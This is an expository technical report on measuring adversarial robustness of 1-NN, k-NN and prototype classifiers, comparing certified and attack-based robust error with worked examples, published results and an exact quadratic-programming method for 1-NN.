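# Certified and attack-based robust error for nearest-neighbour and prototype classifiers

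## Nearest-neighbour classifiers, adversarial changes and robust error

A classifier is a rule that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for each image of handwriting. Its quality is usually measured by its clean error, the share of unaltered test inputs that it labels wrongly. A classifier with a very low clean error can still fail when its inputs change very slightly. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, trace the systematic study of this problem to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who made neural networks change their answers by altering images, often too slightly for a person to see. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, list decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods among the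 other vulnerable classifiers.

Robust error at a given size of change is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets wrong, either unaltered or after some change no larger than that size. Researchers can't compute this share exactly for most classifiers, so they use certificates to bound it from above and attacks to bound it from below. For some nearest-neighbour classifiers, they can compute the exact robust error and check these bounds against it.

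### How the classifiers decide

The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) has no training phase. It stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) takes the majority label among the k closest examples. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed the method in 1951, and it is still used for data mining, recommendation and anomaly detection, according to *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021).

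The choice of k can change the predicted label. If the training example closest to an input is red and the next two are blue, 1-NN classifies the input as red and 3-NN classifies it as blue.

A prototype classifier works like 1-NN but compares the input with a set of reference points, the prototypes, each of which carries a fixed label. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, write the rule as

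f(x) = c(w\*), where w\* is the prototype w in W with the smallest d(x, w).

Here W is the set of prototypes, d is a measure of distance and c(w) is the label of prototype w. If W is the whole training set, the rule is 1-NN. Any result about the nearest of a finite set of labelled points therefore applies to both 1-NN and prototype classifiers. It does not necessarily apply to k-NN with k above 1, where the prediction depends on the labels of several points.

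Learning vector quantization, or LVQ, is the main family of methods for learning prototypes instead of storing examples. Teuvo Kohonen introduced it in the late 1980s. The procedure takes a training example, finds the nearest prototype, and moves that prototype towards the example if their labels agree and away from it if they differ. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, point out that this original rule was heuristic: it minimised no stated cost, and nothing ensured that it would settle down. Generalized LVQ, which Sato and Yamada published in 1995, repaired this with a cost built on the quantity

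(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻),

where d⁺ is the distance from the example to the nearest prototype of its own class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The quantity lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier is right. With d⁺ = 2 and d⁻ = 3 it is −0.2.

Learned prototypes do not have to coincide with training examples, and a small number of them can replace a large training set without reducing accuracy. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Voráček and Hein report a clean accuracy of 97.3% for their trained prototypes and 96.9% for 1-NN.

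### The size of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for MNIST. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the image. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and the literature mostly uses three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the norms work out as follows.

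| Change | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, by 3 and −4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| One pixel of an image, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels, by 0.1 each | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The faint change to the whole image is ten times smaller than the change to the single pixel under ℓ∞, but nearly three times larger under ℓ2. A radius is therefore meaningful only with a stated norm, and a radius of 0.1 in one norm is not comparable with 0.1 in another.

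The best classifier also depends on the norm. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) conclude that, in general, no single boundary is optimal in every norm. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres in a space of about d dimensions. Under ℓ2, the boundary farthest from both classes is a third sphere halfway between them. The best boundary under ℓ∞ is a different surface, which in places is so close to the inner sphere that an ℓ2 change proportional to 1/√d is enough to cross it.

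### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivial to refute.

The attacker's goal here is to cause any wrong label. In other settings the goal is narrower. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as benign and has no use for the opposite mistake. The attacker is usually assumed to have "white-box" access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including the stored training examples if it is a nearest-neighbour classifier. This knowledge greatly helps an attacker find a harmful change, but it does not affect the true robust error, which depends only on whether such a change exists.

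The attacker's capabilities consist of a norm, a perturbation radius ε and any limits on what counts as a valid input. For images, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) counts an attack as successful if it finds a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong and every pixel of x + δ is between 0 and 1.

The limit on pixel values can change whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an image has two pixels, with a right-class prototype at (0.8, 0.8), a wrong-class prototype at (1, 1) and an input at (0.5, 0.9). Without the limit, the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.7, 1.1), at ℓ2 distance 0.28. This is not a valid image because its second value exceeds 1. The nearest valid point on the boundary is (0.8, 1), at distance 0.32. An attack of radius 0.3 can therefore fool the classifier only if pixel values are unrestricted.

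The radius must be modest because robust error counts a changed label as an error on the assumption that a small change to the input doesn't change its true class. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* points out that with a large enough radius, the attacker can turn the input into a real example of another class. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, but the robust error would still count this as a failure.

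### From one input to the robust error

For an input x with true label y, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation as the smallest δ that makes the classifier wrong. Its size is

ε\*(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y.

If the classifier already mislabels x, no change is needed, so ε\* is zero. The true robust error at radius ε is the share of test inputs with ε\*(x, y) ≤ ε.

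Suppose that five test inputs have minimal adversarial perturbations of size 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2. The robust error is 20% at radius 0, 40% at radius 0.5, 60% at radius 1 and 100% from radius 2.2 onwards. At radius 0, only the input that is already misclassified counts, so the robust error equals the clean error. The robust error never falls as the radius grows, because a change that fits within a small radius also fits within a larger one.

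Many papers instead plot robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error, so an upper bound on robust error gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Definitions differ slightly between papers. Voráček and Hein count an input as an error if it lies exactly on a boundary, equally far from a right-class and a wrong-class prototype. This report does the same, which ensures that a smallest harmful change exists, since reaching the boundary is enough. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance to the nearest point with a different predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was correct. An input that the classifier gets wrong can then have a large "robustness radius", so the paper's version of robust accuracy, called astuteness, also requires the prediction to be correct.

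Other papers report the average size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, which Carlini and colleagues list as a common alternative. The average does not show how much the sizes vary. If ε\* is 1 for every input of one classifier, and 0.1 for half the inputs of another and 1.9 for the rest, both averages are 1. But at radius 0.5, the first classifier has a robust error of 0% and the second has 50%.

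### Voronoi cells

The minimal adversarial perturbation of a 1-NN classifier can be pictured using the Voronoi diagram of the training points. The diagram divides the space into cells, one for each training point, and each cell contains all the points that are at least as close to its training point as to any other. As Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain, 1-NN gives an input the label of the training point whose cell it falls in. The decision region of a class is therefore the union of the cells around its training points, and the decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels.

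Under Euclidean distance these walls are flat. A wall between training points a and b is part of their bisector, the set of points x with ‖x − a‖² = ‖x − b‖². When both sides are multiplied out, the term ‖x‖² appears on each and cancels, which leaves

2(b − a) · x = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

This is a linear equation, so the bisector is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. Each cell is the intersection of the half-spaces on its side of the bisectors, so it is convex. The decision region of a class is a union of cells, which need not be convex and can be jagged or consist of separate pieces. With ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance, there are no squared terms to cancel, and the bisectors can bend.

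The distance that the classifier uses and the norm that limits the attacker are separate choices. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier uses Euclidean distance and has only two training points, a blue one at (0, 0) and a red one at (2, 2). Its decision boundary is their perpendicular bisector, the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. A blue input at (0.5, 0.5) reaches this line when the sum of its coordinates rises by 1. The smallest change that achieves this has size 1 under ℓ1, about 0.71 under ℓ2 and 0.5 under ℓ∞, so at radius 0.6 only the ℓ∞ attacker succeeds.

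For a nearest-neighbour classifier, each training point has a cell, the region of inputs closer to it than to any other training point. The size of the smallest adversarial perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest cell of another class. There is one cell per training point, so the search is finite.

For k-NN, each group of k training points has a cell containing the inputs whose k nearest neighbours are exactly those points. Yang and colleagues count at most "n choose k" cells for n training points, each with at most k(n − k) flat sides. The 60,000 training images of MNIST give 60,000 cells for 1-NN and at most about 36 trillion for 3-NN, though many of the 3-NN cells are empty.

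### Why these classifiers make a good test bed

The geometry of 1-NN under Euclidean distance is simple enough that its minimal adversarial perturbation can be computed exactly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The same task is NP-hard for neural networks built from standard ReLU units, so the running time of every known exact method grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. Moving from 1-NN to k-NN brings back much of this difficulty because there are many more cells to search, and only bounds are practical.

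Nearest-neighbour classifiers lack a useful gradient. Most attacks on neural networks compute how the output changes when each pixel shifts slightly, then move the image in the most harmful direction. A nearest-neighbour classifier's output is constant within a cell and jumps at the wall, so its gradient is zero inside the cell and undefined at the wall. An attacker therefore can't use the gradient to choose which way to move the image.

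One way around this is to attack a smoothed copy of the classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, replaced the single nearest neighbour with a weighted vote of all training points, in which a point at distance r has weight proportional to exp(−r²). If there is a red point at distance 1 and a blue one at distance 2, red gets about 95% of the vote. The smoothed copy has a gradient, but its nearest boundary may not be the nearest boundary of the original classifier.

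A failed gradient attack on 1-NN is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues give the same warning about neural networks whose defences hide or distort the gradient, because the attack may stop working while the harmful changes all remain. For 1-NN, one can compute how many of these changes the attack missed.

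## How certified and attack-based error bound the true value

An attack that misses some harmful changes underestimates the robust error. A certificate can only err by overestimating it, because the certified radius may be smaller than the largest allowed change even for an input that no allowed change would harm.

### Two definitions and their order

In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang and colleagues define both errors through the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation, ε\*(x, y). A certificate is a number L(x, y) that is provably no larger than ε\*. An attack produces a change that fools the classifier, of size U(x, y). The smallest harmful change can't be larger than one that the attack has found, so U is never smaller than ε\*. If the attack finds nothing, U is infinite. For every input, therefore,

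L(x, y) ≤ ε\*(x, y) ≤ U(x, y).

The certified robust error at radius ε is

cre(ε) = E[1{L(x, y) ≤ ε}],

and the attack-based robust error, which the paper calls the empirical robust error, is

ere(ε) = E[1{U(x, y) ≤ ε}].

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the population the inputs come from. On a test set, it is the average over the test inputs, so each error is the share of them that meet the condition. The true robust error has the same form, with ε\* in place of L or U.

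The order of the three errors follows in two steps. If U ≤ ε for some input, then ε\* ≤ U ≤ ε, so every input that counts towards the attack-based error also counts towards the true error. If ε\* ≤ ε, then L ≤ ε\* ≤ ε, so every input that counts towards the true error also counts towards the certified error. Averaging over the inputs preserves the order:

attack-based error ≤ true error ≤ certified error.

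The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to 1-NN, prototype classifiers and neural networks. It requires all three errors to use the same inputs and threat model. The inputs counted as successful attacks must also be valid and fool the classifier, and the certificates must be correct.

Attack-based error is a lower bound on the true robust error and certified error is an upper bound, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, while a weak certificate makes it look less robust. An attack that returns every image unaltered gives an attack-based error equal to the clean error at every radius, which is still a valid lower bound. A certificate of zero for every input is also valid, and it gives a certified error of 100%. Developers who publish only attack results therefore have little incentive to strengthen the attack. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified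 Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, describe the same asymmetry in terms of accuracy, noting that attacks lead to an overestimate of robustness and that certified accuracy is an underestimate.

The order also provides a check for mistakes. If the attack-based error exceeds the certified error, something is wrong with the attack, the certificate or the comparison. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes this check for a neural network, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The accuracy under attack was above the certified accuracy at every radius, so the check passed. This doesn't prove that the certificate is correct, because a weak attack may not find the errors that would expose a faulty one.

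The check fails if the two numbers have different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that its attack results cover only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, whereas its certified accuracy covers all inputs. Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 10% and an attack breaks 20% of the remaining inputs. The accuracy under attack is 80% of the correctly classified inputs but only 72% of all inputs. A certified accuracy of 75% must then be wrong because it exceeds 72%, but the error would go unnoticed if it were compared with the 80%.

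Papers also differ in what they mean by "empirical". In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs with a certificate, while Wang and colleagues use "empirical" for attacks.

### Ten test points

The following invented example has ten test points and a radius of 1. The true distance is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the attack distance is the size of the smallest one that the attack found.

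| Point | Certificate | True distance | Attack distance | Status at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Broken (already misclassified) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Broken |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Broken |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Unsettled |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Unsettled |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Unsettled |
| 7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Certified |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Certified |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | Certified |
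| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Certified |

Three attack distances are no larger than 1, so the attack-based error is 0.3. Four true distances are no larger than 1, so the true robust error is 0.4. Six certificates are no larger than 1, so the certified error is 0.6.

Without the column of true distances, which is usually unavailable, the points fall into three groups. Three are broken, because a harmful change is known for each. Four are certified, because a proof rules out any such change. The other three are unsettled, and their share, 0.3, is the gap between the two errors. Point 4 is breakable and points 5 and 6 are robust, but the certificates and attack distances don't show this, since they would be the same if all three points were breakable or if none were.

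The true error may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on whether the attack or the certificate is weaker. The midpoint, 0.45, is therefore no better an estimate than any other value in the interval.

A better attack could move point 4 into the broken group, and a better certificate could move points 5 and 6 into the certified group. Researchers can also combine methods, because the largest of several certificates for an input is a valid certificate, and the smallest of several harmful changes is a valid attack result. Maleki and colleagues combine certificates by first running a method that needs little computation, then running a more demanding one only on the inputs that remain. For one neural network trained on MNIST, the more demanding method alone certified 22% of the inputs, partly because its calculations often failed to converge, and the combination certified 36%. The upper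 bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so the unsettled share fell from 26% to 12% without any change to the network.

### Exact, incomplete and probabilistic certificates

The meaning of a missing certificate depends on the method. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification for neural networks, treat a certification method as a procedure that returns "verified" or "not verified" for a given input and radius. The method is complete, or exact, if "not verified" guarantees that a harmful change exists. It is incomplete if "not verified" can also mean that the method was too loose to prove robustness.

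An exact method computes the distance ε\* itself, so L, ε\* and U coincide. The certified, true and attack-based errors are then equal, and no point is unsettled. Wang and colleagues could therefore give a single robust error for each 1-NN classifier they tested, but needed two for each 11-NN classifier. As Li and colleagues observe, an attack that always finds a harmful change when one exists would also give the true error.

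An incomplete method gives up exactness for speed. Li and colleagues report that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method for neural networks can guarantee a certificate that is even a fixed fraction of the true distance. Greater precision can take a long time to compute even when a method is well short of exact. The tighter of the two methods Maleki and colleagues used took about five and a half hours per image.

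A time limit can also make an exact method incomplete. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) applied an exact method to networks trained on attacked images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the method certified none of the first ten, and the benchmark lists the certified accuracy as approximately zero. Whether the networks are robust on those images remains unknown unless an attack succeeds.

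Exact and incomplete methods can both be deterministic, in which case a certificate is simply a theorem about the input. A probabilistic certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The best-known kind comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They build a "smoothed" classifier, which gives an input the label that an existing classifier chooses most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. If the top label has probability p, greater than one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier keeps its label for every change with ℓ2 size below

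σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is about 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound on it by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each input. They accept a 0.1% chance that the resulting certificate is too large, so they call the certified share of the test set "approximate". They certified 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5. The chance of more than five, which would inflate certified accuracy by over one percentage point, is below one in 50,000. They also give a formal correction and find it negligible when the accepted chance of failure is small.

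These certificates can also be loose. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the method can't certify a distance much above 3.8σ. The limit also applies to a classifier that gives every input the same label, though no change to the input can alter its output.

### Certified error at radius zero

A loose certificate can put the certified error above the clean error even at radius 0, where the attacker can change nothing. At this radius, the certified error counts every input with L = 0. These are the misclassified inputs, whose true distance is zero, and any correctly classified inputs for which the method failed to prove a positive distance. Wang and colleagues note that the certified and clean errors agree if the certificate is exact. They also agree under the weaker condition that every correctly classified input has a positive certificate.

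Their 11-NN classifier with Euclidean distance has a clean error of 0.031 on 1,000 MNIST images and a certified error of 0.038 at radius 0. Voting among ten classes can produce this difference. Suppose five of an image's 11 nearest neighbours are 4s, three are 7s and three are 9s. The classifier correctly predicts 4, but six neighbours, a majority, belong to other classes. The certificate counts all the wrong classes as one class, so it is zero for this image even though neither wrong class has enough votes to win.

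This can't happen on Splice, a set of DNA sequences with only two classes, yet the same classifier has a clean error of 0.306 and a certified error of 0.333 there. The difference is probably due to ties, because coding DNA letters as whole numbers often produces exactly equal distances. A tie puts an input on the decision boundary, where its certificate is zero even if the classifier chooses the right label. The five learned distances in the same experiment make exact ties much less likely, and with each of them the two errors on Splice are identical.

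### When two classifiers can be ranked

Suppose that researchers test classifiers A and B on the same points under the same threat model, and that A's certified error is below B's attack-based error. Then

true error of A ≤ certified error of A < attack-based error of B ≤ true error of B,

and A is proved more robust than B on those points. If A's certified error is not below B's attack-based error, the bounds can't prove this. All of A's unsettled points might be breakable and all of B's might be robust, in which case A's true error would be at least as high as B's. For the ten-point example, with errors of 0.3 and 0.6, a rival classifier is provably better only if its certified error is below 0.3, and provably worse only if its attack-based error is above 0.6.

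Wang and colleagues' 11-NN experiments show how often this rule is inconclusive. They compared the Euclidean distance with distances of the form (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′), where the matrix M is learned in training. Their method, ARML, trains M to make the certificates of the training examples large. An older method, LMNN, trains it to keep examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes apart.

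| Data and ℓ2 radius | Distance | Attack-based error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.0 | ARML | 0.077 | 0.276 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | Euclidean | 0.104 | 0.360 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | LMNN | 0.336 | 1.000 |
| USPS, 2.5 | ARML | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| USPS, 2.5 | Euclidean | 0.751 | 1.000 |

On MNIST, ARML is proved more robust than LMNN because its certified error (0.276) is below LMNN's attack-based error (0.336). Both of ARML's errors are also lower than those of the Euclidean distance, but ARML is not proved more robust than it, because ARML's certified error is above the Euclidean distance's attack-based error (0.104). With 1-NN, the exact errors are 0.222 for ARML and 0.274 for the Euclidean distance, so ARML is more robust, but this does not prove the same for 11-NN. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, ARML has the lower certified error and the Euclidean distance has the lower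 attack-based error.

Ranking classifiers by certified error alone can favour those that suit the certification method. Maleki and colleagues examined two neural networks of identical design, trained differently on MNIST. LP-NN was trained with the same kind of approximation that the low-compute certification method uses, and Grad-NN was not. Their errors at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 were as follows.

| Error | LP-NN | Grad-NN |
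|---|---|---|
| Certified, cheap method | 18% | 58% |
| Certified, tighter method | 12% | 12% |
| Attack-based | 12% | 10% |

Under the method that needs less computation, Grad-NN looks more than three times as vulnerable as LP-NN. The tighter method gives a certified error of at most 12% for both networks. Combined with the attack results, this shows that LP-NN's true error is 12% and Grad-NN's is between 10% and 12%, so Grad-NN is at least as robust as LP-NN.

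Attack-based error alone has the opposite weakness, since it can make a classifier look robust when it is only hard to attack. With Euclidean distance on MNIST, Wang and colleagues' 1-NN classifier has a clean error of 0.033 and an exact robust error of 0.274 at an ℓ2 radius of 1. A simple gradient attack has no direction to follow on this classifier and never moves the image, so the attack-based error stays at 0.033. If the same attack found every failure of a neural network with a true robust error of 0.2, the attack results would rank 1-NN far ahead of the network, even though 1-NN is less robust.

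Published results for neural networks show the same conflict. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. PGD training trains the network on attacked images, IBP training minimises a simple upper bound on the worst-case loss, and MTL-IBP combines the two.

| Training method | Attack-based error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
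| PGD | 27.6% | About 100% |
| MTL-IBP | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| IBP | 43.9% | 44.0% |

MTL-IBP is proved more robust than IBP because its certified error, 35.6%, is below IBP's attack-based error, 43.9%. PGD has the lowest attack-based error and the highest certified error, so it could be the most robust of the three or the least. Li and colleagues report that exact methods have certified high robustness in networks trained on attacked images, where the networks were small enough for those methods, while most incomplete methods can't do so. A certified error near 100% is therefore weak evidence that the PGD network is fragile.

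Even a carefully controlled comparison may not show which network has the lower true error. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks with their own method, AD-CERT, and a competitor, CC-DIST, using the same architecture, training pipeline and certification method. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, AD-CERT's true error lies between 31.6% and 34.8%, and CC-DIST's between 30.0% and 40.2%. AD-CERT therefore has the lower certified error but the higher attack-based error. Melis and colleagues legitimately claim the best certified accuracy, and someone who needs guarantees may reasonably choose AD-CERT, but certified accuracy measures how much can be proved and doesn't establish that AD-CERT's network is harder to fool.

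Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. Certification takes a lot of computation, so researchers often copy earlier results instead of rerunning the experiments. Mao and colleagues criticise this practice because the certification methods and computing budgets differ. When they gave older methods the same treatment as newer ones, much of the newer methods' claimed advantage disappeared.

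### From the tested points to the population

A deterministic certified error and the ranking rule are guarantees only about the tested points. A claim about future inputs from the same population must also allow for chance, because the test set may contain unusually easy examples. Wang and colleagues computed their robust errors on 1,000 randomly chosen test points per data set. On Pendigits, a set of pen-written digits, the clean error of Euclidean 1-NN was 0.032 on the sample and 0.023 on all 3,498 test points.

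Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, gives a simple allowance. For n independently drawn test points, the probability that the measured error falls below the population error by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to a chosen probability of failure δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, t is √(2.996/2,000), or about 0.039. Adding 0.039 to the certified error on 1,000 points gives an upper bound on the population's true robust error with 95% confidence. For the 11-NN classifier with ARML on MNIST at radius 1, a certified error of 0.276 gives an upper bound of 0.315. Subtracting 0.039 from an attack-based error likewise gives a lower bound.

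The allowance shrinks slowly as the test set grows, from about 0.055 for 500 points to 0.012 for 10,000. For the ten points in the example it is 0.39, which raises the upper bound from 0.6 to 0.99, so we can conclude almost nothing about the population. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how much the results vary, so other methods can give a smaller allowance, especially for errors near 0 or 1.

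Some papers use a two-sided version, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and gives 0.043 for 1,000 points at 95% confidence. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses this version to extend a certified share from sampled examples to a population.

Ranking two classifiers on the population requires an allowance for sampling error in each classifier's bound. If each bound may fail with probability 0.025, both hold with at least 95% confidence, and each needs an allowance of 0.043. To rank classifier A above classifier B, A's certified error must therefore be at least 0.086 below B's attack-based error. On MNIST at radius 1, ARML's proved advantage over LMNN is 0.060, which is too small for this method to extend the ranking from the 1,000 tested images to the population. At radius 1.5, ARML's certified error is 0.537 and LMNN's attack-based error is 0.775,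 and the difference of 0.238 is large enough to extend the ranking.

The calculation assumes that the test points are a random sample from the population of interest and that nobody used them to choose or tune the classifier. More test points reduce the margin for sampling error, but the share of points that are neither certified nor successfully attacked stays about the same. Reducing that share requires a stronger attack or a tighter certificate.

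## Computing the exact robust error of a 1-NN classifier

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang et al., 2019) presents the exact method for 1-NN with Euclidean distance. The method sets up one small optimisation problem for each training point of a wrong class and keeps the smallest answer. Partial solutions also provide attacks and certificates.

### One problem for each wrong-class point

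Let z be a test input. Write xᵢ for the training points of its true class and xⱼ for those of any other class. After a change δ, the input is at z + δ, and 1-NN gets it wrong if some xⱼ is at least as close as every xᵢ. For one particular xⱼ, the smallest change that achieves this solves the problem

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every right-class xᵢ.

The factor of ½ only makes later formulas tidier. As with a bisector, the squared terms cancel, and each constraint becomes a linear inequality,

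aᵢ · δ + bᵢ ≥ 0, where aᵢ = xⱼ − xᵢ and bᵢ = (‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖²) / 2.

Minimising a squared length under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic program. Every local minimum of such a program is also a global minimum, and polynomial-time algorithms for it have existed since 1980.

The smallest answer over all the wrong-class points is ε\*. Any δ that satisfies the constraints for some xⱼ makes the classifier wrong, so no answer can be smaller than ε\*. Conversely, if δ makes the classifier wrong, some wrong-class point xⱼ is at least as close to the perturbed input as every right-class point, so δ satisfies the constraints for that xⱼ. The smallest answer therefore cannot be larger than ε\*. If the classifier already gets z wrong, δ = 0 satisfies the constraints for z's nearest neighbour, so the smallest answer is zero.

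The constraints leave out the other wrong-class points, because the label is still wrong if one of them is closer than xⱼ. Yang and colleagues, who developed an exact method at about the same time, instead solve one program for each Voronoi cell, with up to n − 1 constraints for n training points. For MNIST, each program has up to 59,999 constraints, compared with about 6,000 when only right-class points are included.

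Here is a small example in the plane. The input is z = (0, 0), the right-class training points are (2, 2) and (0, −2), and the only wrong-class point is (4, 0). The classifier is right about z, whose nearest neighbour is (0, −2). There are two constraints on δ = (δ₁, δ₂):

- δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 2, so that (4, 0) is at least as close as (2, 2);
- 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 3, so that (4, 0) is at least as close as (0, −2).

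The shortest move that satisfies the constraint for (2, 2) ends at (1, −1) and has length 1.414. It doesn't change the prediction, because (0, −2) is still the nearest training point. The shortest move that satisfies the constraint for (0, −2) ends at (1.2, 0.6) and has length 1.342, but there the nearest training point is (2, 2). Since neither move satisfies both constraints, the smallest harmful change must end where the two bisectors cross, at (5/3, −1/3). This makes ε\* equal to √26/3, or about 1.700. All three training points are 2.357 away from the crossing.

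### Why the problem is easier than for other classifiers

Another way to find ε\* is to build the whole Voronoi diagram and measure the distance from the input to each wrong-class cell. According to Wang and colleagues, building the diagram for n points in d dimensions takes time of order

n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉,

where ⌈d/2⌉ is half of d, rounded up. In the plane this is manageable. For MNIST, with 784 pixels, the exponent is 392. The trouble is that the walls of a cell can meet in exponentially many edges and corners, and the nearest point of the cell may lie on any of them. A quadratic program needs only the list of walls, and its solver can reach the nearest point without listing the places where they meet.

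A 1-NN classifier divides the input space into one convex cell per training point. Neural networks with ReLU units and ensembles of decision trees also divide it into convex pieces, but they can have far more of them. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off. Fixing the on/off pattern leaves a linear problem, but m units allow up to 2ᵐ patterns. Yang and colleagues count up to L^T pieces for an ensemble of T trees with L leaves each.

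The evidence that no fast general method exists comes from proofs of NP-hardness, not from the large number of pieces, since an algorithm might skip most of them. For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in that proof and repaired them. They study whether any input within given linear limits leads to an output within given linear limits. Searching for a harmful change within an ℓ∞ radius is one case of this problem. They show that the general problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

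*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that finding any input with a positive score under a tree ensemble is NP-complete, even with no limit on how far away the input is. The short proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-variable clauses. It turns each clause into a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and a large negative number if it fails, so the sum of the trees is positive only if every clause holds. For 1-NN, finding a wrongly labelled input at any distance is trivial, because 1-NN assigns any training point from another class to that class.

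These are worst-case results, and particular models can be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues used a mixed-integer solver, which handles both yes/no and continuous variables, to compute exact minimal changes for boosted trees and random forests, and they report acceptable running times. The polynomial bound for 1-NN holds for every training set.

### How one program yields both attacks and certificates

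An attacker doesn't have to solve any of the quadratic programs to optimality. Any δ that satisfies the constraints for a single xⱼ is a harmful change, so its size is an upper bound on ε\*. In the example, an attacker can move from (0, 0) straight towards (4, 0). The constraint for (0, −2) holds from (1.5, 0) onwards and the constraint for (2, 2) from (2, 0) onwards, so the attack succeeds at distance 2.

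A certificate needs a lower bound, which comes from a second problem called the dual. Give each right-class point xᵢ a weight λᵢ that is zero or positive, and define

G(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² − Σ λᵢ(aᵢ · δ + bᵢ).

If δ satisfies the constraints, every bracket is zero or positive, so G(δ, λ) is at most ½‖δ‖². Now keep the weights fixed and minimise G over all δ, including those that violate the constraints. Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = Σ λᵢaᵢ, and putting this back into G gives

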